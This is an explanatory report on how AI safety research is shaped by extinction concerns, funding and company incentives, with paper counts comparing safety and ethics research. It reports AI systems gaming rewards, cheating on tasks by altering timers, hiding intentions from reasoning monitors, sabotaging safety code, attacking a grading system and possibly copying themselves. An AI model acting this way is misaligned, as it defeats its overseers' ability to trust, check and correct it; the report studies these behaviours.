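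The warnings had more influence on timing. METR's investigation appeared on 26 August, but Solender dates the burst of bipartisan activity from the week the employees went public, and writes that their warnings revived bills such as Ted Lieu's kill switch proposal. This comparison slightly overstates the warnings' effect, because Congress is usually away in late August and could not have done much about the attack when it first became known. New reports about the incident also kept appearing. In mid-September, *The Express Tribune* carried a report that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. On the day of the Accord, according to Basu, *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

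The attack and the extinction warnings also led to different proposals. Legislators who cited the attack mostly asked for testing and monitoring, which a senator can support without any view on extinction. The Sanders–Casar ban depends on the extinction argument, because few people would permanently prohibit a technology over a break-in that caused little damage. It attracted the most radical support and had the least chance of passing. The warnings probably persuaded some voters and employees that such a ban was reasonable. Congress found it easier to legislate about an actual attack than about a 10% chance of extinction, but by early December it had not passed a law in response to the attack either.

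## How did concern about extinction become a research programme?

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have required the Energy Department to test advanced AI models for loss of control. Nobody could have run such a test when Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, because the machines the book described did not exist and the argument about them was philosophical. Researchers first had to turn that argument into questions they could study on the much weaker systems available at the time.

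### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The most influential attempt to turn this concern into a research programme was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It focused on accidents rather than superintelligence. It defined accidents as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and explained five kinds using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) connects three of the five to older fears about superintelligence.

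| Problem | What the robot might do | Related fear about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it is in the way | A machine told to make paperclips uses up everything people need |
| Reward hacking | Shut its eyes so that it sees no mess | A machine deceives people while pursuing its goal |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because nobody has time to check each decision | People cannot supervise a machine that outthinks them |
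| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet as an experiment | None given |
| Distributional shift | Use office methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | None given |

Machine-learning researchers had already written a good deal about safe exploration and distributional shift, but Amodei and colleagues found less prior work on side effects and reward hacking. Fear of superintelligence therefore seems to have contributed most to research on those last two problems.

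"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) said that researchers could discuss AI accidents without invoking extreme scenarios, which could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Dario Amodei, its lead author, had debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky three years earlier, so he knew the argument about extinction that the paper left out. Leaving it out made the research respectable. A student who thought talk of extinction was absurd could still write a thesis on reward hacking, and a company could fund that work without alarming anyone.

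People who study present harms could use the list too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to real systems and examines what the original definitions leave out about those systems.

### Reward hacking, from a robot to coding agents

Suppose a designer gives a cleaning robot one point for every minute its camera shows no mess. A robot that needs 40 minutes to clean the office earns 20 points in an hour, but one that switches off its camera at the start earns 60. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the difference between what the designer wanted, a clean office, and what the designer could reward, which was only what the camera showed.

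Amodei and colleagues gave several reasons to expect reward hacking. One is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for using bleach, because cleaning an office usually takes a lot of it, the robot may pour the bleach down the drain. A more worrying possibility is that a machine tampers with whatever calculates its reward. If a person does the calculating, the machine has a reason to deceive or coerce that person. This possibility is the closest to Yudkowsky's scenarios.

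Real examples soon followed. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but got its points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there. Although it kept crashing and catching fire, it scored about 20% more on average than human players. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people judge videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

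These failures were harmless and rather funny, but by 2025 commercial models were behaving the same way. In June, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. For example, a model asked to make a program run faster could alter the timer instead. OpenAI researchers had found in March that they could catch much of this cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. But when they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

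An experiment Anthropic published in November 2025 comes closest to testing the original fear. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming and then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving in other ways.

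The result shows that a bad habit learned on programming tasks can spread to more dangerous behaviour, which was only a conjecture in 2016. It does not show how often this would happen by accident, because the researchers taught the model the tricks deliberately. The Hugging Face attack of 2026 is an example from outside a laboratory experiment, since OpenAI's agents also tried to break into the system that graded them.

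### Naming extinction openly

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, took the opposite approach to Amodei and colleagues. They wrote that no technical research agenda they knew of explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. The claim depends heavily on "at length", because the agendas they reviewed included MIRI's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

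Critch and Krueger gave four reasons why researchers had neglected existential safety. It affects so many people that no single researcher can easily pursue it. Computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their work might do. Most of the relevant research also helps with smaller problems, which are easier to explain. Finally, science fiction had made the subject embarrassing. Critch and Krueger welcomed the overlap with smaller problems because it gave people with different concerns a reason to work together.

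Critch and Krueger then examined 29 research directions, describing how each might help prevent extinction and what harm it might do. This approach produced a broader agenda than that of Amodei and colleagues, who mostly asked how a designer can get one machine to behave as intended. Critch and Krueger also considered many people sharing control of many machines, and they listed races between developers and the economic displacement of people among the conditions that could lead to disaster. They argued that fairness and accountability might become necessary for human survival once AI systems had enough power.

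The extinction framing by itself allows researchers to study more than rogue machines. Which topics they choose depends a good deal on who will fund the work, publish it and hire them.

### How a framing selects research

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, is the best-known study of this process. The paper traces AI safety to the study of existential risk and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It identifies four mechanisms that sustain this community: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

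The mechanisms reinforce one another. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers on those same forums. No one has to tell the student to study loss of control, because the people whose opinion the student values all consider it the most important problem, and the student learns from them what a good research question looks like.

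The founders of the *AI Alignment Forum*, a website for technical research, stated that their first priority was "to avert catastrophic outcomes from unaligned Artificial Intelligence". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that someone who expects human-level AI within two years may see no point in spending months on a journal article.

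Funders select topics more directly. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, invited founders to start new organisations through *Project Tailwind*. The programme offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A proposal to audit welfare algorithms would presumably be rejected. Smaller funds can be narrower. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on designing AI systems that accept correction. In its first round it awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, and it has separately paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work.

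Fellowships bring in new researchers. Transformer, an AI publication funded mainly by Coefficient, reported that applications to the training programme MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. MATS matches beginners with mentors, so the mentors' interests influence what new researchers learn to do.

Developers also influence which research gets done, though by different criteria. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", the employee said. A company can be eager to publish research on distant dangers or reluctant to publish anything worrying, and outsiders see only the research it releases.

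### The tests that companies' own policies require

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model abilities trigger which safeguards. A typical framework might state that if a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will guard the model against theft and block dangerous requests before releasing it. To follow this policy, the company has to measure how much help the model gives. It must build a test or pay someone else to build one, and it needs a new test when models become too capable for the old one.

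Silva (2026) observes in *Whose Safety?* that the frameworks have converged on a few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and loss of control. Most frameworks have no trigger for discrimination. If a company found that its model recommended fewer Black applicants for jobs, it might well fix the problem, but a typical framework would not require extra safeguards or delay the release. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee.

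Demand for tests led the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners to publish 322 difficult questions about practical laboratory work with viruses in April 2025. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. A month later, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Virologists could now earn a living by testing language models, even if they had never thought about superintelligence.

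Silva argues that the frameworks determine which evaluations get built, and that the evaluations then influence which research people can fund and publish. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish because a surge in papers on biological risk could also reflect the models' growing knowledge of biology. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their published plans, so their choice of which dangers to cover has some legal force. Europe's code is broader because the AI Act also counts threats to fundamental rights as a systemic risk.

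### Is AI safety a monoculture?

Researchers who share funders, friends and assumptions may all study the same few problems and overlook the rest. Ahmed described this worry in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its charitable fund paid some computer science professors to take a term off teaching and do safety research. Ahmed said the professors treated the money as an ordinary grant and did not ask what ideas it was meant to promote. She also said that some people on the forums advised hiding links to effective altruism. She argued that better disclosure would make it easier to see how some voices were "crowding out others".

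The study is better at describing the community than at showing that it displaced anything. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out other groups, so they could not compare AI safety with AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller compared the two fields and found that researchers in each work mostly with one another. About 74% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with others in ethics.

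People in AI safety also disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, many of whom held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected, and considered the field more divided than outsiders might think. Funders have sometimes paid for disagreement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, held a contest for essays that might change its mind about the risks, and reported receiving 135 entries. But people who disagree about how AI might cause a catastrophe can still all neglect the welfare algorithm.

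The evidence of crowding is stronger within AI safety. Dan Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the individual parts of a neural network do, "misguided". He attributed its popularity to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, light-heartedly listed funding among its attractions for academics: "Funders need grant recipients."

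A closed community may also accept claims too easily. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is small and was coded by one person, so the result is not conclusive, but it suggests that such checks are uncommon.

Defenders of the specialised funders usually argue that nobody else would pay for the work. David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Government agencies had little interest in it, and a young scientist who needed the approval of sceptical senior colleagues would have been unwise to choose it. A field in that position needs donors who already believe in the problem, and unsurprisingly those donors share other beliefs too.

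This explains how the concentration began, but it is a weaker reason for keeping it. Saphra now calls the subject "super, super hot" in universities. Coefficient Giving seems to accept part of the criticism. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* argues that new donors could support areas and organisations that Coefficient's main backer is not well placed to fund.

### Who pays for the research

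Manifund, a funding platform, keeps the most complete public list of donors. Many of its figures are estimates, and they include money for policy and training as well as research.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion, for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
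| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

With a few smaller funds, the 2025 figures add up to about $570 million, of which Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72%. Its share of the money for AI alone is slightly lower, because the $409 million includes a fund for other global catastrophes. Coefficient reports $351 million for technical safety, security and training in 2025. In 2023 it spent about $46 million on AI safety, according to an estimate quoted in the Longterm Wiki, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same work.

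The money comes from fewer sources than the list suggests. Most of Coefficient's funding comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, while Jaan Tallinn pays the other $34 million. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons. Recipients often depend on the same few funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters, and Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026.

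These donors' wealth increasingly depends on the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, that AI fortunes will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI and asks how much safety funding would survive a crash. If AI companies lost value, research into whether they might cause human extinction would shrink too.

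Companies do not publish comparable safety budgets, so their internal spending on safety is mostly unknown. Their pledges are not a reliable guide to this spending either. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, saying the team had struggled to get enough computing power, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

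Governments have contributed less than the largest donors, at least in dedicated grants. In 2023, Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million for outside research, but some of that comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and philanthropies. In the United States, the National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe learning systems in 2023, which Open Philanthropy helped pay for.

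No list like Manifund's exists for work on present harms. The National Science Foundation and Amazon had earlier promised up to $20 million between them for research on fairness in AI, so the two subjects were equal on that narrow comparison. Philanthropic funding is less even. In October 2025 ten American foundations, many of which had joined the $200 million pledge of 2023, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, jobs, education and culture. That averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what Manifund counts for safety in 2025.

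The real funding gap is probably smaller, because researchers on discrimination or labour more often hold ordinary university posts, and no one adds up their salaries and general grants. The categories also overlap, since the OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI risks covers effects on young people. But where a company chooses directly between the two, the difference can be large. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports a pledge worth less than 1% of what Manifund expects OpenAI's foundation to give to AI safety this year.

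### What would companies have paid for anyway?

Money for safety research changes little if companies would have paid for the same work themselves. Critch and Krueger admitted that many of their 29 research directions would "likely be pursued for reasons entirely unrelated to existential safety". This matters to both supporters and critics of the extinction framing, because the framing can't be credited with or blamed for research that would have happened anyway.

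Training from human feedback is the clearest example. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers had tried versions of this on robots and simple games before 2016. The important 2017 paper with the deceptive robot hand came from safety researchers, including Amodei and his co-author Paul Christiano, who wanted a way to give machines goals that nobody could write down. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Any company selling a chatbot would want that improvement, so the method would probably have arrived without any fear of extinction, though perhaps a few years later. If so, safety research helped to make ChatGPT possible sooner, which worked against people who wanted more time.

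Companies now have an equally good commercial reason to study reward hacking, because a programming tool that deletes failing tests is useless to customers. No such product existed in 2016, so the early work owed more to people who were worried about later systems.

Some form of interpretability research would exist without concern about extinction, because banks, doctors and regulators want to know why a model reached a decision. Roytburg and Miller point out that AI ethics research on transparency addresses the same problem, and the American military's research agency began a large programme on explainable AI in the mid-2010s. The attempt to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly in the hope of finding hidden goals, depends much more on the funders and companies that Hendrycks criticised. Transformer reported that Google DeepMind had pulled back from some of this work, which suggests that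 a developer's interest may not last if the results disappoint.

Without concern about extinction, defence ministries, which have studied biological weapons for decades, might still have developed tests for them, but probably later and in secret. Research on whether a model would deceive or sabotage its overseers would have been the least likely to happen, because for most of the past decade no product had failed in that way and no customer was asking about it. Customers have had a reason to ask since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

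## Which safety problems get studied, and which do not?

Hardly any papers at the main AI conferences study whether a model would deceive or sabotage its overseers, or examine police surveillance or the treatment of data workers. Critics of the extinction framing usually give a simpler account, that research on distant dangers has pushed aside research on present harms. Several teams have counted papers in ways that help test this claim, but their results differ widely, mostly because they disagree about which papers are about safety.

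### Overtaken, but not smaller

Silva and Serena Oduro analysed 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, three language processing, and three ethics and society. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. A second model then removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

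| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 2.9 times |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 38 times |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times |
| Safety as a share of all papers | 0.5% | 6.4% | |
| Ethics as a share of all papers | 4.6% | 6.0% | |
| Ethics as a share of the two fields together | 90% | 49% | |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers, but the number of ethics papers also grew faster than the total number of conference papers. If ethics had kept its 2020 share, there would have been about 920 ethics papers in 2025, almost 300 fewer than there were. Safety's share of all papers rose by 5.9 percentage points and that of ethics by 1.4. The share of all other research, mostly ordinary work on making AI work better, fell by the combined 7.3 points.

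The claim that ethics research shrank is therefore false, at least at these conferences, though it might have grown faster without the boom in safety. Silva and Oduro put the share of ethics papers at between 5% and 7% throughout. Since it was 4.6% in 2020 and 6.0% in 2025, it seems to have peaked in between and then fallen. The number of safety papers jumped from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, and then more than doubled. This pattern would appear if safety research drew researchers away from ethics, but also if the spread of chatbots gave thousands of machine learning researchers something new to attack and correct. The conferences accepted 39% more papers in 2025 than in 2024, so ethics research could have lost share that year without losing any researchers.

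The last row of the table is the critics' best evidence. In 2020, nine out of ten papers in the two fields were about ethics, but by 2025 fewer than half were. A student looking for a supervisor, or an official looking for an expert on the dangers of AI, is now much more likely to find someone who works on safety.

### What the definition decides

Safety research has clearly grown enormously, but its lead over ethics in 2025 was only 69 papers and depends on how Silva and Oduro classified borderline subjects. They counted most research on interpretability as safety, even when it examined tiny models that could not hurt anyone. Interpretability and monitoring made up 32.5% of safety papers that year, or about 417. Without those, safety would have had 865 papers, well behind ethics. On the other hand, they classified techniques for training models without exposing private data as ethics, and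 some readers would not.

The definition also affects what the study found about harm. Only 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. But a mention of catastrophic risk alone did not count, so a paper on stopping a model from helping someone start a pandemic might be counted as mentioning no harm to people. The ethics class was defined as research on harms to people and groups, which made a large gap certain. The rule about catastrophic risk does not explain the whole gap, since 37% of safety abstracts mentioned no harm of any kind. Many of these papers are about how models work.

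Silva and Oduro were mainly interested in racism. They found that eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and that none named Black communities. They concede that this is partly because their rules put most research on social bias in language models in the ethics class. Two of their other measures are more convincing because they do not depend on how papers were classified. Of the 254 papers in either class that focused on race, only three used the vocabulary of safety to describe racial harm. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers.

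Some of these papers studied harm caused by safety techniques. For example, researchers found that methods for making models less toxic worked badly for speakers of African American English. An engineer could reasonably call that a safety failure, but the researchers presented it as an ethics problem, so the people who develop such methods may never read about it.

### The same paper under four definitions

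Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, describe the field in almost the opposite way. They searched two databases for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", added some influential papers by following references, and reviewed the 383 that met their criteria. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples or corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems, and papers on extinction made up only part of that group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary safety engineering of aircraft and medicines. They worry that presenting the field as a project to prevent extinction drives away people who doubt that risk.

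Their search terms produced much of this result. A researcher who makes an image classifier "robust" to blurred photographs may not think of the work as AI safety. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the growth that Silva and Oduro recorded, and it left out the online forums and most of the preprints in which people worried about extinction publish. The review shows that a great deal of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it cannot show how much self-described AI safety researchers think about extinction.

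In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) used a broad list of keywords and classed about 12% of the papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 as safety research, up from about 9% in 2022. The two largest topics were false or misleading information, and discrimination and hate speech. Their count therefore includes much of the work that Silva and Oduro treat as a rival to safety research. Silva and Oduro's 2025 figures for safety and ethics add up to 12.4%, close to Chalkidis and Søgaard's total, but this may be partly a coincidence because the two teams used different methods and somewhat different conferences.

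The next table applies each team's rules, as far as they can be applied from outside, to three invented papers.

| Invented paper | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Chalkidis and Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An image classifier that copes with blurred photographs | Reliability | Safety | Safety | Probably not counted |
| A chatbot that gives worse answers to speakers of African American English | Ethics | Ethics | Probably not counted | Safety |
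| A test of whether a model sabotages its overseers | Safety | Safety | Safety | Fits none of the main topics |

Someone could therefore cite a real study to report that safety research ignores racism, that it is mostly about noisy data, or that discrimination is one of its main subjects. The studies disagree almost entirely because they define "safety" differently. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller on 4,317 papers that both teams had classified. They agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. They classified most of the other papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety under reliability or general machine learning.

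A narrow definition of safety research is better for judging the effects of the extinction framing, because a broad one includes work that people would have done anyway, such as research on blurred photographs. But even Silva and Oduro's narrow class contains little that only someone worried about extinction would study. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find out what makes it misbehave) and training models to behave as intended make up 72% of it, and all three are useful to a company that sells chatbots. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were about deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or controlling a model that may be hostile.

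That figure understates how much of this work exists. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshops, company reports and the conference tracks for new datasets and tests, where many dangerous-capability evaluations are likely to appear. But it does show that very little of the work reaches the main programme of the conferences where academics build careers, despite the funders and company policies that favour catastrophic risks.

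### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller selected 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and linked any two people who had written one together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They found that 83.1% of the links were within the same community, either safety or ethics.

To see how this measure works, suppose there are three safety researchers and three ethics researchers. The safety researchers have all written papers with one another, which makes three links. One ethics researcher has written with each of the other two, which adds two links. The sixth link is between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Five of the six links, or 83%, are within a field. If the six researchers had chosen their co-authors at random, the expected share would be 40%, because six of the fifteen possible pairs are in the same field.

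The share of internal links is lower when each field is measured separately, because a link between the fields counts against both. In the example, three of the four links involving a safety researcher are internal (75%), as are two of the three involving an ethics researcher (67%). The real figures follow the same pattern, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics.

The three real figures are exactly consistent with each other if every link is within safety, within ethics or between the two, which suggests that the calculation left out the links of people who work on both. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as "mixed" because their papers matched keywords from both fields. Leaving out their links would exclude many of the people most likely to connect the two fields. But the keywords were broad, so some authors may have been classed as "mixed" only because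 they used a word such as "transparency".

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of these chains, but this mostly reflects how much the whole network depends on a few prolific people, whatever they work on. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%.

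The distance between researchers is weaker evidence of a divide. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% could reach each other within five steps, fewer than the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could do so. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

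Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,555 AI safety and AI ethics papers for engagement with the other field, and classed 95.4% of them as "disengagement". They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the other field, but a paper could receive the label just by never mentioning it. Someone writing about blurred photographs, for example, has little reason to discuss the dispute between safety and ethics.

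Only 32 papers, fewer than 1%, attacked the other field, while 59 tried to combine the two fields' concerns. The public quarrel over extinction barely appears in the research literature, and most researchers work only on their own subject. This keeps the fields apart, but it does not mean that one is replacing the other.

### What companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It included only technical work that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. Better ways of using human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers and interpretability for 24%. One paper studied "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. No papers covered the safety of many AI systems interacting,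 or how to control a model that might be working against its developer.

Delaney and colleagues then asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback does all three, while research on model organisms does none and could embarrass the company or provide evidence against it in court. They therefore expected three subjects to remain neglected unless outsiders paid for them: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and new kinds of AI that are safe by design.

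They were partly wrong about model organisms, since Anthropic's 2025 experiment with a model that learned to cheat is research of this kind. But they had noted that Anthropic might pursue the subject against its incentives. Their warning about interacting systems has held up better. Their search rules missed some relevant work at DeepMind, but two years later a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Silva and Oduro found only 19 safety papers on interacting systems in all six years.

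Laboratory research on AI models might miss what happens once people use them. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The companies focused on training and testing models before release and paid little attention to bias. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation.

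Those percentages make the gap look somewhat worse than it is. They are shares of all papers on generative AI, most of which are about building models and would be unlikely to mention hospitals. The keywords were also narrow. A paper counted as medical only if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so the search could easily have missed one about chatbots and cancer diagnosis. Some differences between companies and universities are still large. After adjusting for authors from elsewhere, Strauss and colleagues counted 53 university papers on misinformation and eight from companies.

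Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the ideology of existential risk, but they did not test either explanation. Their own figures suggest that neither explains much of the gap, because universities, which have weaker commercial incentives, did only slightly better. They also describe a lack of data, which affects universities more directly. Only the companies can see how millions of people use their models, and they have little reason to share records that might show harm. Even academics who care a great deal about present harms cannot study conversations that OpenAI keeps private.

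The companies' research choices matter outside their own laboratories. The companies published fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the six universities, but the company papers received about 50% more citations. Academics who follow the companies' lead will tend to neglect the same problems.

### What hardly anyone studies

The problems in the next table are rare in the counts, and they come from both sides of the argument.

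| Problem | Papers found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk and control | 28 of 2,182 safety papers | Silva and Oduro |
| Interactions between AI systems | 19 of 2,182 safety papers; none of 80 company papers | Silva and Oduro; Delaney and colleagues |
| Surveillance and policing | 27 of 4,226 ethics papers | Silva and Oduro |
| Labour and data work | 58 of 4,226 ethics papers | Silva and Oduro |
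| AI's effects on users' minds and mental health | 10 of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025 | Chalkidis and Søgaard |

People who use the extinction framing talk about losing control of AI, and people who use the present-harms framing talk about surveillance and exploited workers. Neither group's public arguments closely match what its field publishes at conferences. Ethics papers are mostly about fairness (42%) and privacy (23%), but at two of the largest machine learning conferences, almost half of ethics papers are about privacy.

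The simplest explanation is that researchers choose problems they can measure on a computer. An attack on a chatbot either succeeds or fails, and a student can try thousands of them in an afternoon. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on such automatic scores, while about 1% studied people. Among ethics papers, 69% used automatic scores and about 10% studied people. It takes months to interview data workers or follow how a police force uses face recognition. Deception is also difficult to score automatically, because a model that deceives well appears honest.

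Conference counts exaggerate some of these gaps. Sociologists write about labour in journals and books, lawyers write about surveillance in law reviews, and scientists may have good reasons not to publish research on biological weapons. But machine learning researchers are the ones who know how to change the models, and they may never see a finding that appears only in a law review.

AI's effects on users' minds are the clearest case of a present harm that both fields have missed. Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for research on deskilling, in which people lose abilities they hand over to a machine, and on addiction to chatbots. In 2025 they found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction. The university and company papers that Strauss and colleagues examined included none on addiction or relationships with chatbots, although families were already suing the chatbot company Character.AI over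 harm to teenagers. This gap is hard to blame on attention to extinction, because the main conference on fairness and accountability also gave far more space to false information than to effects on users' minds.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect:

- Regulators do not require the work.
- Companies profit when people use their products more.
- The harm is hard to observe.
- Easier problems bring quicker publications.
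- Academics follow the industry's lead.

They present these claims as impressions, not findings. So few people could equally be studying deception because the harm is hard to observe and researchers are drawn to quicker results. Profit matters more for research on dependence on chatbots, because the best remedy may be a chatbot that encourages people to stop using it.

Research on auditing is scarce too. Only 13 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study were mainly about auditing or evaluation by outsiders, and fewer than 1% audited a system. Strauss and colleagues counted 22 papers on disclosure, auditing and standards from all eleven institutions combined. The outside auditors promised under the White House Accord will therefore have very little published research on which methods work.

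## Do independent evaluators depend on the developers they test?

Outside auditors can test only the models that companies let them access. The claim that only the leading developers can manage the danger therefore has a parallel in research. If the gravest risks appear first in the newest models, safety researchers need access to those models, and the companies that own them decide who gets it. A researcher who distrusts OpenAI may still need OpenAI's permission to study the models it is building.

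### Why do safety research at the frontier?

Amodei compares studying alignment on the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that researchers also need to see models early. Outsiders used to test the final version shortly before release. According to Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such a test could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with its successor, long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers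 every place where the model runs, and testing the model alone cannot reveal this.

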